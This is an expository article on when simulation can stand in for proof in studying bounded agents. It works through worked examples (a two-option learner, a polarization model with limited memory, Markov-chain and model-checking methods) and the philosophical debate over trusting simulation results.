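# Simulation in place of proof in the study of bounded agents, and when its results are reliable

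## Bounded agents and why their behaviour is simulated

A bounded agent is a decision-maker, human or artificial, with limited memory, information, time or computing power. Researchers in economics, psychology, biology and computer science study what happens when such agents follow a given decision rule, a procedure for turning what an agent knows into a belief or a choice. They ask whether an agent using the rule finds the better option, whether a group of such agents reaches a stable state, and how long that takes. An analytical proof holds for every case that its assumptions cover. Where researchers cannot find a proof, they write the agents as a computer program and observe what they do. How far the result can stand in for a proof depends on the researcher's choices, from the wording of the claim to the number of times the program runs.

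The study of bounded agents began with the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed an agent who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes it, knows every option, foresees the consequences of each and can work out which is best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing this agent with one whose choices fit the information that organisms can actually get and the computing they can do. The phrase "bounded rationality" followed in 1957.

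### Limits on information and limits on computation

Simon named limits on information and limits on computation separately, and an agent can face one without the other. In chess, both players see the whole board and know all the rules, so they lack no information about the position and are limited only by computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them.

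The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* has an even purer case, from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Someone with 140 logically independent beliefs already holds everything needed to check them for consistency, yet the check involves about 1.4 × 10^42 items, some 20 billion years of work for a very fast supercomputer. (The entry calls these items pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure is 2^140, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

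A coin of unknown bias is the opposite case, because no amount of calculation will reveal the bias to someone who has not tossed the coin. Likewise, a person selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives cannot calculate what the next buyer will bid.

Memory limits are hard to classify as limits on either information or computation, since a forgotten result is information that the agent once had. Simon allowed that part of an agent's "environment" may lie inside its own skin, as a fixed constraint on what it can do. Someone writing a simulation can separate the two limits in practice. The limit on information is the list of quantities that the decision rule may read, and the limit on computation is in the rule itself. One such rule is satisficing, Simon's term for searching until an option meets some level of aspiration and then stopping. It is a heuristic,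 a decision rule that saves effort by ignoring some of the available information. A researcher who changes both limits at once will not know which of them produced the result.

Bounded agents are also harder to reason about than perfect ones, as Simon explained in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). If an agent always picks the best option, its environment determines its behaviour, so the theorist need only study the options. A bounded agent's choice depends on the procedure it uses, so the theorist has to describe that procedure and follow it through. A program is a natural way to do this.

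### A learner with two options

In a small example, a learner chooses at every step between option A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and option B, which succeeds with probability 0.6. The learner does not know these probabilities and remembers only which option it last tried and whether that option succeeded. It repeats the option after a success and switches after a failure. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analysed this rule for a gambler with two coins of unknown bias.

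The learner can be in four states, one for each possible last result, and its present state fixes the probabilities of the next:

| Last result | Next: A succeeds | Next: A fails | Next: B succeeds | Next: B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A failed | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B succeeded | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B failed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A process of this kind, whose next state depends with fixed probabilities only on its present state, is a Markov chain.

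To simulate the learner, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and counts a success if the number is below the chosen option's success probability. Suppose the learner starts with A and the draws are 0.31, 0.72, 0.55, 0.64 and 0.48. It succeeds with A, tries A again and fails, switches to B and succeeds, tries B again and fails, then returns to A and succeeds. This is one run, a single execution of the simulation from given starting conditions. Its horizon, the number of steps after which the program stops, is five. The learner chose B on two of the five steps, or 40% of the time.

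Computers calculate such draws by a fixed procedure from a starting number called the seed. Anyone can repeat the run exactly by using the same program and seed, while a different seed will usually give different draws and a different share for B. The two success probabilities are the model's parameters, the quantities that can be adjusted. The parameter space is the set of all combinations of values they can take, here every pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The run above used one point in that space and one seed, and lasted five steps.

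A little algebra gives this learner's long-run share of steps on B exactly (five in nine), so there is no need to simulate it. Robbins also described a rule without the limit on memory. It keeps a running average of the results from each option and picks the option with the higher average, except at certain prearranged and increasingly rare steps, when it tries A or B regardless. With probability 1, its success rate approaches that of the better option. The simple learner keeps going back to A because it forgets earlier results. Ignorance of the two probabilities alone cannot explain this, since both rules start out equally ignorant of them. Robbins expected statisticians to use random sampling to approximate the performance of rules that are difficult to solve fully.

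### Why proof becomes hard

If each agent remembers its last five results instead of one, it has 4^5 = 1,024 possible states, because each result has four possible values (A or B, success or failure). Ten such agents together have 4^50, or about 1.3 × 10^30, joint states. A computer that examined a billion of these a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all.

The number of joint states matters only if the agents affect one another. If they do not, a researcher can analyse one agent with its 1,024 states. But if an option succeeds less often when many agents choose it, each agent's chance of success depends on what the other nine are about to do, so the researcher must consider their joint state. If the agents are interchangeable, it is enough to count how many are in each state, but this reduces the total only to about 3.7 × 10^23. A simulation does not need to list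 all these states. It stores fifty remembered results, updates them at each step, and visits at most 10,001 joint states in a run of 10,000 steps. It therefore takes little computation, but leaves nearly all the joint states unvisited.

A proof can avoid checking states one by one if some regularity covers them all. Thresholds often prevent this. An agent who accepts any offer above a fixed level responds differently to offers just below and just above it, so methods that assume small changes have small effects fail there. The proof then needs separate cases. Ten agents, each above or below its threshold, give 1,024 combinations at a single step and up to 2^200 possible histories (about 1.6 × 10^60) over twenty steps. The proof must cover all of these or show that most cannot arise.

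A theorem of Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On the Predictability of Coupled Automata*, shows how much the difficulty of predicting agents' behaviour depends on the exact form of the rule. Their agents are identical machines with a finite number of states and no randomness. At each step, a central rule counts how many agents are in each state and sends them all the same signal, 0 or 1. Together with an agent's current state, this signal determines its next state. The problem is to predict the state of every agent after T steps.

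Agents in the same state receive the same signal and move together from then on, so groups can merge but not split. If the rule for the signal mentions no particular state, such as "send 1 if some state holds three or more agents", the signal depends only on the group sizes and stays constant until groups merge. With K states and a constant signal, every agent enters a fixed loop within K steps. There can be at most K mergers, so simulating about K^2 steps is enough to predict any later moment.

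For rules that depend in an essential way on a named state, however, such as "send 1 if more than half the agents are in state 7", Buss and colleagues proved that the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. They concluded that no general method seems to be better than simulation. They also proved that no algorithm can correctly classify every rule as easy or hard.

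The theorem is about the worst case, so particular systems under a "hard" rule may still be simple to predict. Prediction also becomes easy in the formal sense, whatever the rule, if the number of agents stays below a fixed limit. But the obvious method, following the joint state until it repeats, could still take 10^30 steps for ten agents with 1,024 states each.

Agents that adapt to one another raise a further difficulty, because each is learning about a target that moves as the others learn. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, studied a standard model of such adaptation, the replicator dynamic. If $x_i$ is the share of strategy $i$ in a population and $A$ is the table of payoffs, the share changes at the rate

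$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left((A\mathbf{x})_i - \mathbf{x}^{\mathsf{T}}A\mathbf{x}\right),$$

so that a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population's average and shrinks when it earns less. Andrade and colleagues started from a system of polynomial equations on a 17-dimensional sphere that earlier researchers had shown capable of carrying out any computation. They then embedded that system, without approximation, in the replicator dynamic of a suitably large game. Whether play ever enters a certain region now corresponds to whether a certain program ever halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every game and every starting point, whether learning gets close to an equilibrium.

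Simulation cannot get around this result, because a run that has not reached the region may still reach it later. But the proof uses a specially constructed game played in continuous time. For the step-by-step version of the dynamic, Andrade and colleagues could reproduce only computations of bounded length. Mathematicians also understand the learning dynamics of many ordinary games well.

A system that is hard to predict in detail may still allow a simple answer to a broader question. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2003) studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by fixed local rules. They found that some automata whose individual cells can be predicted only by simulation become predictable in a coarser description. Similarly, a researcher who cannot predict what each of ten learners will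 do may still be able to prove something about their average behaviour.

### Three situations

How much a study must rely on simulation depends on how much mathematics is available. *Why Agents?* (Axtell, 2000) sorts simulations of interacting agents into three situations on this basis.

In the simplest case, researchers can write down equations for the whole process and solve them algebraically or numerically. They then use simulation to check a numerical solution, to build a distribution of outcomes from random draws, or to show the answer to people who do not read equations. Axtell's example is a queue at a bank, where a program sends in customers at random times and records how long they wait. The two-option learner is another example of this case.

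More often the equations exist but researchers can solve them only in part. The economist H. Peyton Young studied a model in which agents with finite memories bargain repeatedly and occasionally act at random. He proved which of the many possible conventions prevail in the very long run, but not how long that takes. When Axtell and colleagues simulated the model, they found that a population could stay stuck in some other convention for a time that grew exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. Simulation can also lead to proof. In a model where agents meet in random pairs and trade, Axtell found that the number of meetings needed to reach equilibrium rose in proportion to the number of agents, over populations from ten to a million. This result prompted him to look for theorems about the process, some of which he proved. The equations also exist for ten interacting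 learners with five-result memories, but the table of transition probabilities has 10^30 rows.

For the remaining models, whose equations are intractable or not useful to write down, simulation may be the only systematic method available. Axtell's example of a provably difficult case is the system of Buss and colleagues.

The borders between Axtell's categories are not sharp. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated neighbours on a grid who copy one another's cultural traits, and found that medium-sized grids ended up with the most distinct cultures. He and an eminent mathematician tried to put the model into mathematical form and failed, but Axtell still lists it among the partly soluble models.

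### What a missing proof means

Axtell remarked that when an equation has no solution in familiar functions, this is often because people have explored so little of the "infinite library of functions". Similarly, when people say a proof is not feasible, they are describing the methods they have and the effort they have spent. The claim itself could still be true or false.

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, two players repeatedly play a game where one's gain is the other's loss, and each chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. Their average play is certain to approach equilibrium. In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, so that a hundred times as many steps would cut it by a factor of ten. Experiments long seemed to support the conjecture,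 but decades passed without a proof, and it turned out to be false. In 2014 Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted it for the case where an adversary chooses between equally good replies. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the weaker version, which has no such adversary, with a rate of $t^{-1/3}$, at which the same tenfold improvement takes a thousand times as many steps. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) then proved that even without ties the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero.

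In other cases the claim is true but is proved only later, and AI is changing how long that takes. For *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6.0 Astra helped to refine one convergence argument and to construct a counterexample. The researchers had completed an analysis for games with two actions on each side, and the model extended it to a larger class of games. The researchers then rewrote the results substantially and filled gaps in the reasoning. Anyone who justifies a simulation by saying that no proof was feasible should therefore say which methods they tried, and when.

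## What a simulation can establish and what needs a proof

Whether a missing proof matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A single run is enough to establish some claims about bounded agents, while for others no number of runs will do. The two-option learner, which repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure, gives an example of each:

| Kind of claim | Example | What runs can do |
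|---|---|---|
| An outcome is possible | The learner can choose A five times in a row | One run in which this happens settles it |
| A universal claim is false | It is false that the learner chooses B at least as often as A in every run | One counterexample settles it, such as the earlier run with B on two steps of five |
| An outcome has a certain frequency | The learner chooses B on most steps in a certain share of 100-step runs | Many runs with different seeds give an estimate |
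| One rule beats another | The learner succeeds more often than an agent who picks at random | Runs give an estimate for the success probabilities tried |
| Something always happens | Whatever the two probabilities, the learner chooses the better option more often in the long run | Runs can count against it but cannot establish it |
| A factor is necessary | Only agents who forget fall short of the better option's success rate | Runs can count against it but cannot establish it |

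A claim about how often something happens needs a stated distribution. "The group splits in 70% of runs" is clear only if the reader knows how the researcher drew the seeds, the starting states and any parameter values that varied. If the researcher drew parameter values uniformly, the 70% holds for that distribution, and real groups may have quite different values. The estimate also has Monte Carlo error, the uncertainty that comes from using a finite number of runs.

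Comparisons between rules have the same limits. With success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the learner succeeds on 55.6% of steps in the long run, and an agent who picks at random succeeds on 55%. In a few short runs, the random agent could easily do better. Even a million runs at these probabilities would not establish how the two compare at 0.1 and 0.9.

Calling a factor necessary is a universal claim, because it means that no agent without the factor ever produces the outcome. In the table's example, forgetting is not necessary, because an agent with a perfect memory who ignores it and tosses a coin at every step also falls short of the better option.

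### A run as a deduction

Axtell describes each run as a sufficiency theorem, an idea he takes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. If model A produces result R, the researcher has established that R follows from A. His frequent co-author Joshua Epstein explained in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999) that this is because every computation has a corresponding logical deduction. The starting state serves as the axioms, and the program's rules lead from each state to the next as rules of inference do.

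Random draws are no exception, because the computer calculates them from the seed. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, gives the example of the linear congruential method, which turns each number $x_n$ into the next by

$$x_{n+1} = (a x_n + c) \bmod m,$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after division by $m$. With the toy values $m = 16$, $a = 5$ and $c = 3$ and a seed of 2, it produces 13, 4, 7, 6 and 1. Dividing by 16 gives draws of about 0.81, 0.25, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.06. A learner who starts with A fails on the first draw, switches to B and then succeeds four times in a row. Anyone can check this with pencil and paper. That this learner, with this seed, chooses B on four of its first five steps follows as strictly as any theorem in mathematics.

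This theorem is very narrow, though. With a seed of 7, the same learner chooses B only once. A researcher who tries a thousand seeds has what Epstein calls a "distribution of theorems", and generalizing from those to untried seeds is induction, as in an opinion poll. The deduction also starts from the code, so if the code has a mistake, the conclusion follows from the wrong premises.

Epstein accepts that agent models are less general than classical theories. The law of gravitation applies to any two masses, while an agent model covers a much smaller set of cases. He thinks the loss of generality is worthwhile if the model fits the data better.

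A run can also show that agents following a particular rule can reach an equilibrium, and how many steps they took. Economists sometimes prove only that an equilibrium exists, by showing that its absence would lead to a contradiction. Such a proof gives no way of reaching the equilibrium, and agents may never get there. Epstein and Ross Hammond devised a simple game in which agents can reach almost none of the equilibria.

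### Why no number of runs shows necessity

Suppose a researcher runs a model that includes some factor a thousand times, and every run ends in the same result. This shows that the factor, together with the model's other assumptions, was sufficient for the result in those thousand runs. It doesn't show what happens in models without the factor. The researcher can build some of those too, but there will always be others that nobody has built.

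Marks (2012), in *Analysis and synthesis*, treats a model as a long list of assumptions joined by "and". If the model fails to produce the result, the failure counts against the whole combination, and any single assumption could be responsible. Twenty assumptions that can each be switched on or off give more than a million models. Marks concludes that simulation can disprove a proposition but in general cannot prove one. He also cites the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam's remark that necessity is well defined only within a stated class of models.

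Sufficiency alone is also weak evidence about how something came about. Epstein and his colleagues simulated the Anasazi, a people who lived in a valley in Arizona until about 1300, and compared the simulated settlements with the archaeological record. He points out that a model in which the Anasazi stumbled around backwards and blindfolded might also produce the right settlements, but nobody would accept it as an explanation. In his later work, he treats it as normal for several models to be sufficient. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (Epstein 2023) proposes using evolutionary computing to search for families of agent rules that produce the same pattern, then choosing between them with new data or experiments.

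A simulation can prove a result when there are few enough cases to run them all. In ten steps, the two-option learner can meet only 1,024 sequences of success and failure. A program that runs all of them, starting from A, therefore proves its results for ten-step runs from that start. Marks gives a more famous example of a narrow search, James Watson and Francis Crick's work on DNA, which he regards as a simulation with metal rods and brass atoms. Other people's experiments had left so few possible structures that Watson and Crick could recognise the right one once they had built it. Even so, their 1953 paper announced "a structure" for DNA rather than "the structure".

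### Polarization among agents with limited memory

Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018), in *Rational social and political polarization*, used a simulation to argue that it is possible for agents who weigh their evidence correctly, but cannot remember all of it, to split into opposing camps. Social psychologists usually put polarization down to irrationality, such as biased reading of evidence.

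In their model, 50 agents discuss a single proposition, for example that a defendant is guilty. There are 500 reasons in all, each with a fixed strength for or against the proposition. The program draws the strengths from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most reasons are weak and a few are strong. An agent adds up the strengths on each side and believes the stronger side, with a conviction equal to the difference. At each step, a randomly chosen agent shares one of its reasons, also chosen at random, and every other agent adds it to its own.

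Some of the agents have unlimited memory. The others can keep only seven reasons and must drop one whenever they receive an eighth. Singer and colleagues tried three rules for forgetting:

- "Simple-minded" agents drop a reason at random.
- "Weight-minded" agents drop the weakest reason, whichever side it supports.
- "Coherence-minded" agents work out which side all eight reasons favour and drop the weakest reason against that side. They drop a reason for their own side only if they have no opposing ones left.

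The coherence rule can make a trivial reason drastically change an agent's conviction. In one example, an agent holds reasons of strength 10, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the proposition and 7 and 6 against it, so it believes the proposition with strength 1. It then hears another reason in favour, of strength 0.5. The rule makes it drop the opposing reason of strength 6, and its conviction rises from 1 to 7.5.

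Singer and colleagues measured how many steps the group took until all the agents held the same reasons. They also ran a version in which each agent received a random reason from the outside world at every step. The averages were:

| Agents | Discussion only | With outside reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | 61,291 steps | 372 steps |
| Simple-minded | 3,633 steps | Never settled, but formed no camps |
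| Weight-minded | 794 steps | 140 steps |
| Coherence-minded | Only 36 of 1,000 runs converged | None of 1,000 runs converged |

Forgetting at random speeds up agreement because everyone hears a reason once it is shared, while unshared reasons gradually disappear. Weight-minded agents agree even sooner because they all prefer to keep the same strong reasons. Coherence-minded agents who lean different ways drop different reasons. They typically form two camps, each of which grows more convinced and comes to share one set of reasons. In over 71% of the cases where a group split after discussion alone, the smaller camp had at least a fifth of the agents.

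### What the polarization runs support

Singer and colleagues limit their claim about the real world to explaining how rational belief formation "could possibly" produce polarization. Logically, one run that ends in two camps would be enough to show that the coherence rule can produce it. The thousands of other runs support statements about how often polarization happens in the model.

The simulations don't test whether the coherence rule is rational. Singer and colleagues defend its rationality by philosophical argument. They describe a weight-minded agent who can remember four reasons and holds two for a proposition, of strength 6 and 7, and two against it, of strength 6 and 8. A new reason of strength 5 in favour leads the agent to believe the proposition. But because the new reason is the weakest, the agent forgets it and returns to the belief it had just rejected on fuller evidence.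 The coherence rule never has this effect. A reader who still thinks the rule is irrational can accept every number in the table and reject the paper's conclusion.

The study also shows that a result can hold in every run tried and still have exceptions. With outside reasons, none of the first 1,000 coherence-minded groups reached agreement. Singer and colleagues then ran the simulation a million times and found that a few groups, fewer than 100, did agree on a view, always within the first nine steps. Someone who had stopped at 1,000 runs might well have concluded that such groups always polarize.

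By contrast, convergence can be proved for agents with unlimited memory. In discussion without outside reasons, 32 of the 1,000 runs had not converged when the program stopped them at 100,000 steps, but they were certain to converge eventually if continued. These agents never lose a reason. At any step, a reason that somebody holds has at least a 1 in 25,000 chance of coming up, because its holder speaks with probability 1 in 50 and then picks it with probability at least 1 in 500. With probability 1, therefore, each of these reasons is eventually shared, and the whole group then holds the same collection. The argument works for any finite number of agents and reasons, with a different figure in place of 25,000.

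The proof also shows that agents in this model must have limited memories to disagree forever, which the simulation runs could not establish. Other causes can produce the same outcome outside the model. Singer and colleagues mention a model by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass in which agents polarize because computation lowers their utility.

Singer and colleagues tested whether the result was robust, meaning that it persists when parameter values or assumptions change. They varied the number of agents from 3 to 200, the number of reasons from 100 to 1,000 and the memory limit from 3 to 25. The qualitative pattern held every time. When agents could remember half of 100 reasons, 68.2% of groups still polarized through discussion alone, compared with about 95% in the original set-up. These checks widened the result's scope, which is the set of agents, parameter values, test problems and horizons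 for which a researcher asserts it.

Singer and colleagues also tried two milder forgetting rules. Agents who favoured coherence only when their belief was already strong polarized in 68.4% of runs without outside reasons. Agents who counted reasons for their own side double did so in 49.3%. They argue that any rule giving some weight to coherence should allow some polarization, because it must sometimes lead agents with different beliefs to treat their evidence differently and move apart. This is plausible, but agents who move apart for a while may still agree later. Tests of three rules cannot establish a claim about every such rule, which needs a proof.

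### Wilson's theorem

The economist Andrea Wilson proved a related result in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014). Her agents are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and a rule for moving between them. The two-option learner is a finite automaton with four states. According to Singer and colleagues, Wilson showed that such agents can polarize when they hold different beliefs before seeing any evidence.

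An automaton much simpler than Wilson's model shows how this can happen. The agent remembers only a score from 1 (surely false) to 5 (surely true). It moves up one after favourable evidence and down one after unfavourable evidence, but stays put once it reaches 1 or 5. Two such agents start at 2 and 4 and see the same evidence, one favourable item followed by two unfavourable ones. The agent at 4 goes to 5 and stays there. The other goes to 3, back to 2 and then to 1, so the same evidence leaves them at opposite extremes.

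Wilson concludes that agents with limited memory can polarize, and so do Singer and colleagues, but their results cover different agents. Wilson's result is a theorem, so it does not depend on which numbers of memory states anyone has tried on a computer, but it does assume that the agents' prior beliefs differ. Singer and colleagues object that some of the priors in models of this kind may be irrational, and that the agents do not influence one another, so the models do not explain why groups form. Their own agents differ at the start only in which reasons they hold, and form camps through discussion. But the evidence for how often this happens comes from the group sizes, memory limits and rules that they tried.

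A coherence-minded agent is also technically a finite automaton, with about 1.5 × 10^15 memory states, one for each way to hold seven reasons out of 500. But Wilson's theorem applies to the agent only if it also meets all the theorem's other assumptions.

### The dispute over opacity

Many economists would not count even a well-tested simulation as a contribution to theory. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Computing the Perfect Model*, searched for "simulation" in the titles of papers in five leading economics journals. They found 47 papers in one database and 112 in another, a substantial proportion of them about statistical methods. Economists readily use computers to solve equations they have already written down, but they are much more suspicious of using a program to imitate a society of agents and see what happens.

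One complaint about simulation is that runs are only examples, since other parameter values might give very different results. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski reply that a numerical table can contain essentially the same information as a formula. This is fair for the values in the table, but a formula also covers the values in between.

Another complaint is that the computer is a black box. Several combinations of parameters may lead to the same result, so it can be hard to tell which part of the model is responsible. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski answer that researchers can usually find out by running the simulation again and changing one thing at a time. They think the remaining resistance arises because economists tend to believe that people understand a result only if they can derive it themselves, and in a simulation the computer derives it.

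*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's general version of this worry. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result, and essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of creature they are, could not possibly know them all. In an average run of Singer and colleagues' model with unlimited memory, agents hear reasons about three million times. Someone who checked one of these events every second without stopping would need 35 days for that run and 97 years for a thousand like it.

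This does not contradict Epstein's point that each run is a deduction. Claus Beisbart and John Norton similarly argue that simulations are more like arguments than like traditional experiments. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich (2010), in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*, object that Epstein's account neglects the difference between derivations that people can carry out and those they cannot. But a deduction can be valid even if nobody can follow it. The remaining question is what justifies believing that it is valid. Mathematicians face the same question with the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps. They accept it although its proof relies on a computer and no person can check every step.

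Durán and Formanek answer that people can be justified in believing a result without surveying the steps, provided that a reliable process produced it. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of an espresso machine, where one good cup makes it likely that the next will be good only if the machine is reliable. They name four grounds for calling a simulation reliable: verification and validation (checking the program against the described model, and the model against the real system), agreement between differently built models, the track record of similar simulations, and expert judgement, which they regard as the weakest. Each ground needs further support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

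Their answer suits some claims better than others. A researcher can show that an outcome is possible by publishing one short run in full. Readers can check that run by hand, so opacity hardly matters. For an estimate from a million runs, they have to trust the whole process. Even if that process is reliable, a million runs don't cover every case, so they can't prove a claim about all cases.

Methods that don't use computers can be opaque too. An experimenter who gives a patient a drug does not know every step between the dose and the recovery. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, compare simulations with the thought experiments that philosophers have long used, such as Kant's question of what would happen to promises if everyone broke them when convenient. Someone who imagines a society relies on assumptions about people that they may never have put into words.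 A programmer has to write these assumptions down, so others can criticise or change them.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman use a model by Elliott Wagner, retold as a story about aliens, to illustrate how badly people can predict a model's behavior by imagining it. The aliens want to mislead humans, who are trying to learn what the aliens' words mean. With two words, no meaningful language develops, as most people would guess. With three words and a certain pattern of deceptive aims, the system becomes chaotic. The aliens fool the humans for a while, the humans catch on, and the advantage keeps shifting between them at unpredictable times. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman had expected the third word to make no difference.

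## Solving exactly what can be solved first

Some of the claims about the two-option learner that no number of runs could establish have short proofs. The learner leaves an option only when it fails, so it leaves A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. In the long run it must go from A to B as often as it comes back. If $b$ is the share of steps it spends on B, then

$$0.5(1-b) = 0.4b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.4} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 55.6\%.$$

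The argument works for any other pair of probabilities. If A fails with probability $f_A$ and B with probability $f_B$, the learner's long-run share of B choices is $f_A/(f_A+f_B)$, which is above one half whenever A is worse. The learner's long-run failure rate is $2f_Af_B/(f_A+f_B)$, the harmonic mean of the two failure probabilities. An agent who picks at random has a failure rate equal to their arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean is smaller unless the two probabilities are equal, so the learner fails less often than the random agent whenever one option is better.

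A program measures an average over a finite run, which differs slightly from these long-run figures. If a learner starts with A, its chance of being on B is 0% at step 1, 50% at step 2, 55% at step 3 and 55.5% at step 4. Over 100 steps, its expected share for B is 54.9%. With 10,000 runs of that length, a correct program should usually land within about 0.1 percentage points of this figure, so comparing its result with the long-run 55.6% would wrongly suggest a mistake.

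### Testing a program against a solved case

A solved case lets a researcher test the program before using it on models that have no solution. Here is what a correct program and three faulty ones would report as the long-run share for B:

| Program | Success probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 | Success probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.6% | 90% |
| Switches after a success instead of a failure | 45.5% | 10% |
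| Uses A's success probability for both options | 50% | 50% |
| Counts successes instead of choices of B | 55.6% | 82% |

The last mistake does not show up at 0.5 and 0.6, because the learner's success rate equals its share for B whenever A succeeds exactly half the time. Testing at more than one point is therefore worthwhile.

For a program with many interacting learners, the researcher can switch off the interaction and check that each learner still spends five ninths of its steps on B. This doesn't test the interaction code, so the next step is to solve a very small interacting case. Suppose there are two learners, and each option's success probability drops by 0.1 when both choose it. Solving the chain shows that both are on A 20.7% of the time, on different options 49.6%, and both on B 29.8%. On average, each spends 54.5% of its steps on B.

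Suppose a programming error lets the first learner switch options before the program works out whether the second has succeeded. The average share for B is still exactly 54.5%, but the learners are on different options 54.5% of the time instead of 49.6%. Only a comparison of the whole distribution would reveal the mistake.

### Methods for larger models

The same approach works for any model whose states fit in a computer's memory. As Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations*, explain, the researcher lists the states and puts the probabilities of moving between them in a table $P$. If $a(0)$ is the list of starting probabilities, the probabilities after $n$ steps are

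$$a(n) = a(0)P^n.$$

This assumes that the model is a Markov chain, so if agents remember earlier results, those results have to be part of the state. Izquierdo and colleagues used the method on a model of walkers who look for warmth and houses on a 33-by-33 grid. A single walker has only 1,089 possible positions, so they could calculate exactly how many of 100 walkers would be in a house after 50 steps and compare this with simulations. The simulated results were far from the exact ones with 100 runs but close to them with 50,000.

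Even when a transition table is too big to write down, a researcher can use it to find absorbing states, which the process never leaves once it enters them. This requires knowing only which moves are possible. If a finite model can reach an absorbing state from every state, it is certain to end up in one.

Izquierdo and colleagues give an example with two learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each learner cooperates with a probability that is always a multiple of 1/16. It becomes 1/16 more likely to repeat an action after a satisfactory payoff and 1/16 less likely after an unsatisfactory one. The only unsatisfactory payoff is the one for cooperating while the other defects. The model has 289 states, and two are absorbing, meaning that the learners never leave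 them. In one, both are certain to cooperate, and in the other, both are certain to defect. If the learners begin with probabilities of 0.875 and 0.625, they end in full cooperation with probability 0.635 and in full defection with probability 0.365.

Probabilistic model checking automates this kind of calculation. The researcher describes the model to a program such as PRISM and asks a precise question, such as whether a learner that starts with A has a better than even chance of failing twice in a row within five steps. The program works through all the states the model can reach and calculates the probability. Here it is 0.501, so the answer is yes. A simulation would need about a million runs to distinguish this from 0.5. The answer holds only for the given parameter values and number of agents, and the number of states grows as quickly as in any other exact method.

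For very large populations, researchers can often replace the random process with a differential equation. Suppose each learner acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and B succeeds with probability $0.6 - 0.2x$ when a share $x$ of the population is using it. A still succeeds half the time. The share then changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = 0.5(1-x) - (0.4+0.2x)x.$$

The right-hand side is positive when $x$ is below 0.5 and negative when $x$ is above 0.5, so the share approaches one half from any starting point. This method assumes that the population is large and that agents respond to the overall share, not to particular neighbours. By the usual approximation for random fluctuations, the share would typically be about 15 percentage points from one half with ten learners, but only half a point with 10,000. *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (2022) describes the general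 principle that if the deterministic system leads to the equilibria of a game from every starting point, a large random population will, with high probability, end up near them.

### When the long run is too long

An exact answer about the infinite long run may be useless for a finite time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma model, Izquierdo and colleagues added a small chance that a player does the opposite of what it intended. The learners then no longer stay forever in either absorbing state, full cooperation or full defection. One mistaken defection moves them away from full cooperation, but one mistaken cooperation has no effect on full defection. As mistakes become rarer, the long-run share of time spent in full cooperation tends to zero.

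Suppose each player makes a mistake once in 1,000 choices. Starting from full cooperation, only about one mistake in 250 leads to full defection before the learners recover, so reaching full defection takes around 120,000 steps on average. More than nine in ten runs of 10,000 steps would not reach it.

The same problem arises in economists' models of how conventions spread. In a simplified version, everyone uses technology A or B. At each step, an agent chooses B if at least 40% of the group used it at the last step, and otherwise chooses A. Agents make mistakes 5% of the time and choose the other technology. If everyone starts with A, the group moves to B only when at least 40% make a mistake at once. This takes about 1,000 steps in a group of ten. In the long run, that group spends over 99.99% of its time with B as the convention, because going back takes at least seven simultaneous mistakes.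 A group of 100 spends an even larger share of its time with B in the long run, but the first move to B takes about $10^{25}$ steps, which would take a computer some 500 million years to simulate at a billion steps a second.

If the 100 agents sit in a ring and look only at their two neighbours, the change usually takes no more than a few dozen steps. One neighbour using B is now enough to make an agent choose it, so small clusters spread. Ellison (1993) drew this contrast in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluding that history largely determines what a large population does when everyone meets everyone, while the long-run prediction is more relevant when people interact with a few neighbours.

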